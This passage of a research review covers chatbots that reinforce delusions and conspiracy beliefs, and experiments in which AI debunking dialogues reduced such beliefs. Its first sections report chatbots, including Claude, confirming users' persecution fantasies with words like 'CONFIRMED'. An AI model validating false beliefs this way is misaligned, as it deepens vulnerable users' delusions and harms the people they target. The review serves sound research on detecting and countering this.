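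A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect fell by half in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted almost twice as long.

The largest effect overall was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This effect took about two and a half turns to fade by half, so the effects of repeated delusional messages could add up. At about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, the accumulated effect had multiplied the odds of another delusional message by seven or more. Chandra and colleagues leave this out of their model, in which the chatbot composes each reply afresh. A chatbot that calls a photograph doctored while discussing a conspiracy theory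 might treat the point as settled from then on. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid bad answers and whether they can recover after giving one.

Researchers can't ethically drive people into delusions deliberately, so the evidence shows only that some messages tend to follow others. A conversation about faster-than-light travel is likely to stay on that subject whoever is leading it. The labelling model also saw the three messages before the one it was labelling, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike. The labels record what users wrote, which may differ from how firmly they believed it.

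### How a delusion differs from a conspiracy theory

Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Many committed conspiracy theorists seem to fit that description. In *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?*, Veling, Sizoo and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on conspiracy theorists and people with paranoid delusions, and found that the main differences were social. People with paranoid delusions almost always think they are the only target of a plot, and usually no one else shares their belief. Conspiracy theorists believe in a plot against many people and belong to a group that agrees with them.

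Delusions and conspiracy beliefs may also have different origins. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* proposes that delusions grow out of strange experiences and conspiracy beliefs out of mistrust of the usual sources of knowledge. It argues that neither is generally a sign of a disordered mind.

People who believe many conspiracy theories are often anxious or depressed, but *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* found that they are less distressed if they assume their friends agree. The comfort seems to come from the assumption, so it might not require much actual agreement. A chatbot that confirms a solitary person's suspicions might provide some of the same comfort, though the study did not involve chatbots.

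The boundary between conspiracy theories and delusions is not sharp. Stories about 5G masts and microchips in vaccines circulated widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) describe how such stories can also become part of vulnerable people's delusions in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*. They cite evidence that people prone to delusions were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about the pandemic. Someone might read about the microchip theory on a forum and then become convinced that doctors had implanted a chip in them.

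Most of the 19 cases were closer to delusion than to conspiracy theory, since the users believed they had made a private discovery or had a special bond with the chatbot. They are therefore limited evidence about communities like QAnon. Chatbots handle famous theories better than claims that nobody has yet refuted, such as a user's suspicions about their own neighbours. QAnon's followers also have other believers to turn to if the chatbot disagrees. Spirals like those in the logs therefore seem more likely with a new or personal theory than with a famous one.

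### How often chatbots confirm false beliefs

Only the chatbot companies can see enough conversations to estimate how often this happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that the chatbot's replies could give the user false beliefs. They rated it severe if the chatbot made up information or confirmed a delusional belief, for example by telling a user they were right about a government plot.

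Severe cases made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief.

In some of these conversations, users spent 30 to 50 or more exchanges describing conspiracies by relatives, colleagues, criminal networks or intelligence services to watch and persecute them. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof. Users often began with a vague suspicion and added more plotters as the conversation went on. Moderate and severe cases of reality distortion most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely from outright fabrication.

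In one group of about 50 conversations, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and similar stories, and appeared to act on them by sending confrontational messages, ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most still believed the story when the conversation ended. The announcements are a rare sign of such a belief moving towards public posting, but the researchers couldn't see whether anyone published one or how readers responded.

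In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe reality distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average, and so did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Problematic conversations also became more common in this collection during 2025, especially from about June. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed or because different people had started leaving ratings.

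The distortions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, such as whether a partner was in love, so the overall rate is not specific to conspiracy theories. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed a belief that grew over weeks of chats, and many users who adopt a false belief never tell the chatbot. On the other hand, the classifier made mistakes. It came within one severity level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a person might have called some of the "severe" cases moderate.

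Even a small error rate matters when dangerous conversations are so rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.07 percent of users in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent would be about 560,000 people.

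OpenAI's 0.07 percent and Anthropic's 0.076 percent measure different things. Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, whereas OpenAI counted people who showed symptoms, whatever the chatbot said. Many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have received a sensible reply. OpenAI's figure would probably not include someone who came to believe a popular theory about a stolen election.

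OpenAI published these estimates in October 2025, just after retraining ChatGPT's default model to avoid affirming such beliefs. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the August version. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user who has already sent many messages writes that planes are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, and suggests talking to a friend or a doctor.

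## The experiment in which a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs, and its 2026 correction

The chatbots in the harmful logs mostly confirmed what their users told them. In early 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand paid Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. The chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average. *Science* published the result that September as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Later experiments have reused the experiment's central method, the debunking dialogue.

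In June 2026 *Science* warned readers about errors in the article's data, and the researchers have since released a corrected version. The corrected data still show a fall in conspiracy belief of about 20 percent. The more detailed effect sizes below come from the original article.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers ran the experiment twice, as Study 1 in January 2024 and as Study 2 in February and March. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and then the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence. The researchers had instructed it to write an assertion the participant would agree with, without calling it a conspiracy theory or judging it. The participant's rating of that sentence was the first belief score.

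The analysis covered only people who had described a conspiracy theory, believed it more than they doubted it, and accepted the summary as accurate. In Study 1, 72 percent of 1,055 people met these criteria. Another 21 percent either said they believed no conspiracy theories or described something that wasn't one.

The researchers randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to a debunking dialogue. The rest served as controls and chatted with the same model about American health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. In the conversation about pets, the chatbot argued against the participant's preference, so these participants also spent several minutes disagreeing with it. Their belief scores did not differ significantly from those of the other controls.

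All participants knew they were talking to an AI. For the debunking dialogues, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to "very effectively persuade" the user to stop believing the theory, and to use simple language. The prompt also included the theory and the participant's belief score, and the participant's own explanation was the opening message. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model could not search the web, but its replies often ran to hundreds of words. Afterwards, participants rated the same sentence again. The researchers contacted Study 1 participants again after ten days and two months.

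The experiment needed a control group because everyone in the analysis started with a high belief score. Some of those scores would have been high partly by chance, and such scores tend to fall at a second rating even if nothing happens in between, an effect called regression to the mean. Belief in the control groups fell by only 1 percent in Study 1 and 3 percent in Study 2, so regression to the mean explains little of the result.

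### What a tailored answer has to answer

One participant was sure that the Moon landings had been staged in a film studio. The participant believed that the Van Allen belts, zones of radiation around the Earth, would have killed any astronauts on the way, and that the few people who knew the truth had to keep quiet for reasons of national security. The participant also asked why China had never sent anyone if a landing was possible, since it had the money and every reason to show off.

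A useful reply to this person has to explain that the Apollo crews crossed the belts within hours and received a small dose of radiation, and why a rich country might not yet have landed people on the Moon. Other participants with the same theory cited the movement of the flag, the lack of stars in the sky or the supposed involvement of the film director Stanley Kubrick. An article that dealt with those points could be entirely correct without addressing this participant's reasons. GPT-4 Turbo received those reasons before it wrote its first reply.

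The chatbot was also polite. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), it praised one participant for "critically examining historical events", but added that what could have happened is different from what the evidence supports. After discussing the Illuminati, a secret society that supposedly controls world events, another participant told the chatbot that this was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

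The researchers later put a version of the chatbot, called DebunkBot, on a public website. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) describes a conversation with it about the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. When Dollman pointed out that the outbreak began close to the virology institute in Wuhan, the chatbot first said that it understood the point and that it was natural to question such coincidences. Dollman then brought up trust in large organisations and bias among scientists, and the chatbot's next messages turned to those subjects.

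Dollman thought the chatbot stuck too closely to the user's agenda and found it a little evasive about particulars. Its most convincing reply came only when Dollman asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. The choice of topic also exposes a weakness in the method. Serious people still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, but the chatbot was instructed to argue against whatever theory the user had named.

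### How far belief fell

In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. Average belief in the debunking group fell by 21 percent, from about 84 to the mid-60s. In Study 2, the difference between the groups was 12.3 points, and belief in the debunking group fell by 19 percent.

Study 1 had opened with a questionnaire about 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Study 2 left it out because the researchers worried that it had put theories into people's heads and so inflated the number who reported believing one. They also stopped participants from pasting text, so that nobody could easily have another chatbot write their answers. The effect was smaller than in Study 1 but still substantial.

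The researchers also give the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the starting scores were spread. On that scale the effect in Study 1 was 1.15, while a review of earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had found an average of 0.16. It isn't fair to conclude from these figures that the dialogues were about seven times as powerful. Study 1 left out everyone who doubted their theory, which bunched the starting scores together and makes the same fall in points look larger. Many of the earlier studies also included people who had never believed the theory and so had less belief to lose.

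In Study 1, the drop in belief lasted, and the debunking group's average score changed by less than one point between the end of the conversation and each follow-up. About a third of the participants did not complete the two-month follow-up, but the dropout rate was almost the same in both groups, and those who left the debunking group had started with similar scores to those who stayed. Even if every missing participant had gone back to their original belief, the average effect after two months would still have been about 11 points. Study 2 had no follow-up, so the evidence for a lasting effect comes from one sample of several hundred people.

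The most common theories concerned the Kennedy assassination, aliens, COVID-19 and the September 11 attacks. Belief fell significantly for all but one of the 12 main types of theory. The difference from the control group was 11 points for theories that fraud had decided the 2020 US election and 12 points for theories about COVID-19. People who believed the election was stolen were therefore open to evidence, at least during a conversation with no other believers present.

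Belief also fell among firm believers, though by less. Among participants who gave the highest rating when asked how important the theory was to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points more than in the control group. The true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to 11 points. Among people who accepted nearly all of the 15 well-known theories, the effect was about 9 points. People who trusted AI and institutions more tended to change their minds more.

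A professional fact-checker rated all 128 claims the chatbot made in a sample of conversations about 11 topics. The fact-checker judged 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. So, at least in those conversations, the chatbot didn't win people over by making things up. Its account may have been one-sided, though, because it was instructed in the system prompt to persuade. A one-sided selection of facts will still point to the right answer on a theory as badly supported as the faked Moon landings, but it might not on the origin of COVID-19.

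### Other theories and intended behaviour

The conversations also affected belief in theories that participants had not discussed. In Study 1, participants rated the 15 well-known theories again after the conversation. The researchers excluded any that matched the participant's focal theory. Average belief in the others fell by 3 points in the debunking group and rose by almost 2 in the control group.

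Most participants had not believed many of these theories to begin with, which limited how far the average could fall. For the theories that a participant had believed, belief fell by 9 points in the debunking group and 3 in the control group. After two months the groups were still about 5 points apart. These changes are small, but they suggest that some people became more sceptical in general. This matters because, in Starbird's work on frames, people who give up one claim can easily find another that fits the same story.

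General scepticism would be a bad result if it also made people doubt real conspiracies, so the researchers tested for this in two ways. In Study 2, 1.2 percent of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's programme of experiments on mind control. Their belief did not fall significantly, but the group was so small that the effect could have been anything from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Study 1 participants also rated three true conspiracies alongside the 15 others. The debunking group became slightly better than the control group at telling true from false, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These results are encouraging, but a larger study is needed to confirm that the chatbot does not weaken belief in real conspiracies.

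Study 2 measured participants' intentions. After a debunking dialogue, people were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. These two responses would affect a community differently, since only members who argue bring the counterevidence to the others. Participants became slightly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and few had wanted to protest in the first place.

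The researchers also tried to measure behavior by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant to sign it. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For one participant who believed that the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition calling for more openness about aliens. When other people judged 404 of the petitions, most judges agreed that the petition opposed the theory in only 199 cases, so the researchers dropped the measure. The failure shows that a model can argue well against a theory in one task and accept its premise in another.

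### The errors and the corrected data

In February 2026, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, awarded the article its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. In May, the researchers told the journal that they had found problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In June, the journal published an expression of concern, which editors use to warn readers about a paper they are still looking into and which is less serious than a retraction.

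Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The published analysis code did not apply the rules for including participants as the article described, and the public dataset contained extra rows that an error in merging code had added. The inclusion rules decide who counts as a believer, so applying them differently can change the average. Extra rows can make a result seem more certain than it is, because they look like additional people.

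The accepted manuscript reports 774 people in Study 1 and 1,553 in Study 2, a total of 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190. The researchers also excluded people who said that the summary of their theory was wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

On 29 September 2026, the researchers posted final corrected data in the article's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After proper screening, 748 participants remain in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. The primary analyses include the 2,044 of them who rated their theory both before and after the conversation, 146 fewer than the 2,190 first reported. The new files also show how the researchers handled test records and people who attempted the study more than once.

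The archive's summary still says that belief fell by about 20 percent, and that the effect lasted two months and extended to people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The researchers had already told *Science* that the corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In June the journal was still evaluating that claim. The documentation for the September archive mentions corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, but cites no correction notice in *Science*.

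The errors were embarrassing for a prize-winning paper, but they probably did not create the effect. A net change of 146 participants is unlikely to explain a difference of 12 to 17 points across more than 2,000 people. The researchers did the reanalysis themselves, but they have published the data and code others would need to check it.

New experiments are better evidence, because mistakes in the old dataset can't affect them. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments there. His statement includes no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

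### Who took part, and whether they meant it

The participants were Americans who take online surveys for money. They had to pass attention checks and, before they could begin, write coherently about their experience of surveys. People who distrust universities or would never describe their beliefs to a stranger were unlikely to take part.

The researchers also tried the dialogue on people from a different survey company, whose participants tend to pay less attention. Of the 901 who started, only 211 passed the checks, and the analysis included 101 of those. Their belief fell by 11 points, but there was no control group. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to one company's unusually diligent volunteers, though the checks still removed most of the people who started.

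Visitors to the DebunkBot website were not paid. Among those who finished and shared their data, Dollman found that 61 percent were less certain of their theory after the conversation, 23 percent had not changed and 17 percent were more certain. Again there was no control group, and the visitors were an unusual group. More than two-thirds were Democrats or leaned that way, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. Some were probably joking or testing the chatbot, since 6 percent gave their theory a score of 0 both before and after. The largest group, 9 percent, began and ended at 100. A debunking dialogue can therefore seem to work on people who choose to have one, but few of these visitors resembled QAnon's bakers.

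Participants could easily tell that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, so they may also have lowered their scores to please the researchers or to be polite to a chatbot that had been polite to them. However, people who were only being polite would have had little reason to keep their scores down two months later, when the conversation was long over. Rand also told Nieman Lab that the dialogue worked just as well in a follow-up in which the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief. If people had been trying to give the expected answer, the warning should have increased the effect by making that answer clearer. Politeness could still have influenced all of these results, because each relies on what people chose to report.

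Participants may also have deferred to a machine that seemed to know everything. Ana Stojanov, a lecturer at the University of Otago, told the Science Media Centre that AI can act like an "all-knowing other". Effects were larger among people who trusted AI more, which fits this idea. But belief also fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points among people with minimal trust in AI, so deference probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

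Stojanov added that the study confirmed that tailored interventions work better than generic ones. The experiment couldn't confirm this, because it compared a tailored argument with a chat about something else, and nobody received a generic argument against their theory. The tailoring, the amount of evidence, the courtesy and having to think about the subject for eight minutes might each have contributed to the drop in belief. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues compared eight versions of the dialogue to separate such causes.

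Most participants also still leaned towards their theory at the end. In Study 1, 27 percent of the debunking group finished below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. MIT Sloan's press release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), described about one in four participants as having "disavowed" the theory. That is too strong, because someone who scores 45 is unsure. The paper itself more carefully describes them as having become uncertain.

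A partial loss of belief could still matter, since a person who is 66 percent sure that officials rigged an election may be less willing to join an angry crowd outside a counting centre than one who is 84 percent sure. But the experiment did not test this. Its only evidence about behaviour is what people said they would do, and their answers to the protest question, the closest to this example, showed no clear change. The mock posts that Costello and colleagues later collected are somewhat closer to real behaviour.

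Participants spoke to the chatbot alone, and the researchers did not observe them afterwards in any groups they belonged to. The researchers acknowledge that the dialogues might not work on people who take part in conspiracy groups or events, and that few entrenched believers are likely to seek out a debunking chatbot. A member of such a group would go back to friends who had not had the conversation and could offer new reasons to believe. The two-month follow-up shows that belief can stay lower in ordinary life, but not whether it would stay lower among those friends.

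## What makes debunking dialogues work and where they have been tested

Researchers have since varied the dialogue's features one at a time to find out why belief fell in the original experiment. They have also tested the dialogue on theories that seemed harder to dispel because they rested on old prejudice, suited a political party or were only days old.

### Eight versions of the same conversation

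For *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had 1,290 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, each in one of eight versions of the dialogue. The baseline version closely copied the original, and the other seven each changed one feature.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The system prompt asked for information, not persuasion | 11.6 |
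| Concise | The system prompt asked for replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The statement that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated their belief before writing out their evidence | 10.3 |
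| No Facts | The system prompt banned evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline. Its system prompt still instructed GPT-4 to persuade the participant and make clear that the theory was false, but it ruled out counterevidence, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason. The model used analogies, stories and emotional appeals instead. In its first replies, 91 percent included a request to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of September 11. The model made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

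Costello and colleagues called the No Facts result a null effect in a 2025 version of the paper, but the current version reports a small fall in belief. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it had no group that talked about something unrelated. In the team's next experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after an irrelevant chat.

The Overt and Adversarial versions tested whether the dialogue works by catching people off guard. Neither warning made a detectable difference. But both sets of instructions still called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental", so they did not fully remove the appearance of neutrality.

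The Just-the-Facts version is the closest to an ordinary chatbot. Its system prompt asked GPT-4 to describe the evidence accurately and address the participant's claims in detail, but did not ask it to change anyone's mind. The model made far less effort to build rapport, and belief fell just as much. A chatbot may therefore not need instructions to persuade if it brings up the relevant counterevidence, which the default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number game rarely did.

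Length also made little difference. The Concise version used an average of 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the baseline, and made about a third fewer factual claims. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to persuade people by overwhelming them with information.

The statement that participants rate often includes their own evidence, so someone could lower their score after conceding a single bad argument and still hold the theory. The Abstracted Summary version addressed this by leaving that evidence out of the statement, and belief fell at least as much.

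These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points or so, which is more than half the baseline effect. A friendly manner or a warning could still make a smaller difference that the experiment missed.

The researchers also had language models classify GPT-4's replies. Belief fell more in conversations where the chatbot rebutted claims with evidence or cited credible sources, but not in those where it built more rapport or told more stories. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because some theories have more evidence against them, which could affect both the chatbot's replies and the participant's belief. Still, participants who changed their minds mostly credited facts and logic, while many of the others complained of thin evidence or a biased chatbot.

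A second experiment, with 903 people and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 points after a single message that answered the participant's reasons. After allowing for the control group, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79 percent of the dialogue's effect, though the true share could be anywhere from 58 to 100 percent. In principle, a person who knew enough about the subject could write such a message.

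### Whether people must know it is an AI

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether the same arguments would work if they seemed to come from a person. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o for two rounds, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an "expert". In some conversations, they also instructed the model to write in a more human style. Neither change made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5.

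The deception only partly worked. Of the participants who expected an expert, 45 percent later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The study had no comparison group that discussed something else, so it is better evidence about the label than about the size of the conversation's effect.

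Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a team in the Netherlands and Germany independent of the original researchers, reached a different conclusion about the label in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. In a control group that talked about the fire service instead, belief rose by almost 1 point.

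The researchers had expected the opposite, because people might be less embarrassed to admit a mistake to a machine. To make the human partner believable, they added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less threatening to their freedom to decide for themselves.

Part of this difference may come from who remained in the sample. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained could have been more trusting than the group that knew it was talking to an AI. The subject may also have mattered, since people may be warier of what a machine tells them about their health than about the Kennedy assassination. The researchers also suggest that people have become more suspicious of chatbots since the earlier experiment.

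Suspicion of a chatbot can also make it less persuasive on other subjects. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to see a chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive in a conversation about a misconception. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A conspiracy believer who has heard that a chatbot favors the other political side may be less persuaded by the same evidence.

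Boissin and colleagues agree with Ballot and colleagues that the dialogue's effect doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine. Ballot and colleagues also provide rare evidence from outside the United States, though only from another English-speaking country. Boissin and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on English and Western sources may argue less effectively elsewhere.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

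"Street epistemologists" try to talk people out of false beliefs without presenting evidence or counterarguments. They ask how someone came to a belief and how reliable their way of reaching it was. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot that asked participants for their reasons and then their doubts, and offered no facts of its own.

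The study surveyed 2,036 Americans in April 2024. Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 10, and the researchers chose one that each person leaned towards believing. Some participants then discussed a conspiracy theory with the chatbot, some wrote down their doubts about one, and others wrote down their reasons for believing one. Belief fell in all three groups, with no significant differences between them.

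Another group wrote down their doubts about a statement on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief in the statement fell by about as much. So asking people to examine a belief may weaken it whether or not it is false, while evidence should mainly weaken false beliefs. None of the exercises had a significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere.

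Every group completed some exercise, so the study can't show how far scores would have fallen without one. It also didn't include a chatbot that supplied facts. Still, together with the No Facts result, it suggests that reflection alone does little for the people who worry researchers most. A practical advantage of a questioning chatbot is that it can't spread errors about the theory if it makes no claims about it.

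### Antisemitic theories

In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether facts could weaken belief in conspiracy theories about Jews, which might seem resistant to facts because they are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, they asked 2,432 Americans about six such theories, including the claims that Jewish families manipulate world events and that historians exaggerate the evidence for the Holocaust. About half (1,224) rated at least one theory as more likely true than false and took part in the experiment.

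One group discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to make the strongest case it could against the theory and to focus on facts instead of scolding. A control group discussed working from home. A third group also discussed working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories were dangerous.

The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control conversation and 9.3 points more than the bare warning. People who read the warning could easily guess what the researchers wanted, so any wish to please the researchers should have lowered their scores too. The 9.3-point gap is therefore the better estimate of the arguments' effect.

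The participants' explanations also show why one standard rebuttal would not address many believers' reasons. The researchers counted the separate claims people made in support of the conspiracy theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the American population, and 60 percent of those claims came from only one participant each.

The dialogue did not significantly change how participants felt about Jews on average, but most had not started out hostile. Among the 266 who rated Jews unfavourably at the start, favourability rose 7.3 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Correcting a false belief may therefore slightly reduce the prejudice connected with it. But the dialogue had less effect on belief among the people who most strongly believed the antisemitic theories as a whole.

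About 900 participants returned after roughly five weeks. Average belief in the debunking group, which had fallen from 82 to 67 after the conversation, was now 70. But the control group's scores had also drifted down, so the researchers estimate that about half of the immediate change remained. The effect was less durable than in the original experiment, where it barely faded over two months. Among participants who had started out hostile to Jews, a direct comparison of the groups no longer showed a significant difference in feelings toward them.

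### The 2020 election

Debunking dialogues have had the smallest effects on the belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report two experiments they ran before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud. In the first, some participants talked to a chatbot that used information to rebut their particular claim. Others talked to one that also fitted its arguments to values they had described earlier. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that contradicted the claim without giving reasons. The second experiment compared the information-only chatbot with the one that gave no reasons and with a chat about cats and dogs.

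In the main analysis, Hopkins and colleagues found that the information version lowered people's confidence in their own fraud claim by 4.1 points more than bare contradiction in the first experiment, and by 4.4 points more than the chat about pets in the second. In the sample that the researchers had specified in advance, the differences were only 2.4 and 3.1 points. Appealing to people's values brought no significant improvement. The strongest deniers changed most, although their confidence also had the most room to fall.

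The original experiment found a difference of about 11 points for theories of this kind. The reason for the much smaller effect here is unclear. An approaching election may have made people more defensive, and the participants were nearly all past Trump voters. Differences between the samples may also have contributed.

The participants also rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 outcome, a broader question than whether their own claim was right. In the sample specified in advance for the second experiment, the information version lowered this rating by 2.8 points and bare contradiction lowered it by 3.3, so the evidence gave the chatbot no visible advantage. In the main analysis, though, only the information version had a significant effect. Compared with bare contradiction, neither version in the first experiment improved expectations that officials would count the 2024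 votes fairly.

A University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found almost no effect. Most participants' views at the end were indistinguishable from their views at the start. The study attributes this to mistrust, certainty and partisan identity. But the chatbot strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so participants may not have received the kind of argument that worked elsewhere.

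### Theories that are only days old

A debunking chatbot has few published rebuttals to draw on just after a sudden event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello and colleagues tested the dialogue soon after two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025. Within a week of the Butler attack, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11 percent believed it.

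Starting three days after the Butler shooting, the researchers recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views of it. About a week after Kirk's death, they recruited 1,042 people with conspiratorial views of that event. They assigned about half of each sample to a debunking dialogue with Google's Gemini. The others either discussed cats and dogs with Gemini or read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event, with citations.

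Both shootings happened after Gemini's training had ended, so the researchers wrote a summary of the news into its system prompt. The summary included confirmed facts, such as the Butler gunman's name, his registration as a Republican and his $15 donation to a Democratic fundraising site. It also listed claims that investigators or reporters had refuted, such as false identifications of the gunman, and marked questions such as his motive as unresolved. Gemini had no other source on the shooting in the first experiment, but in the second it could also search the web to check facts.

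Even with the system prompt, Gemini wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in their analysis, but removing them made little difference to the results.

In the Trump experiment, the dialogue lowered belief in participants' own theories by 7.0 points more than the chat about pets and 5.6 points more than the list. In the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. Reading the list therefore lowered belief by only about a point more than chatting about pets.

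Gemini had access to the facts on the list, but it could also select those relevant to a particular suspicion and explain their implications, which readers of the list had to do themselves. Gemini was also told to persuade, and the conversation took about seven minutes. Neither instructions to persuade nor a full conversation proved essential in *Just the Facts*, so the selection and explanation of facts probably account for much of the advantage. Meyer and colleagues cite an earlier study on genetically modified organisms in which a chatbot did no better than a written list, but that list contained arguments, so it already included some explanation.

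Little information was available in the conversations about Trump, and Gemini relied less on evidence there than GPT-4 had with the classic theories. It more often urged caution, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. For example, it distinguished the lack of a full explanation from a cover-up. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations Gemini argued much as GPT-4 had about the classic theories.

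The dialogue did not increase trust in the official account of the Butler shooting, perhaps because hardly any official account existed. After Kirk's death, it raised trust by about 5 points compared with the chat about pets, but not significantly more than the list did.

Belief in new theories may also be easier to weaken because supporters have had little time to gather evidence or commit themselves. But debunking a theory this early carries a risk that doesn't arise with the Moon landings. Gemini was instructed to argue against conspiracy theories before investigators had finished their work, so if there had been a real plot and the evidence had not yet come out, it would have argued against the truth. Costello and colleagues accept that some unfolding events may involve real conspiracies, and hope that the debunking would then fail, at least where evidence of the plot was available.

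### Facts, frames and belonging

Costello, Pennycook and Rand conclude that many believers respond to evidence much more than researchers had assumed. Their results are hard to reconcile with the view that people hold conspiracy theories only to show loyalty to a group. They are less of a challenge to Starbird's argument that people need better frames, because the experiments didn't separate the effects of facts and frames.

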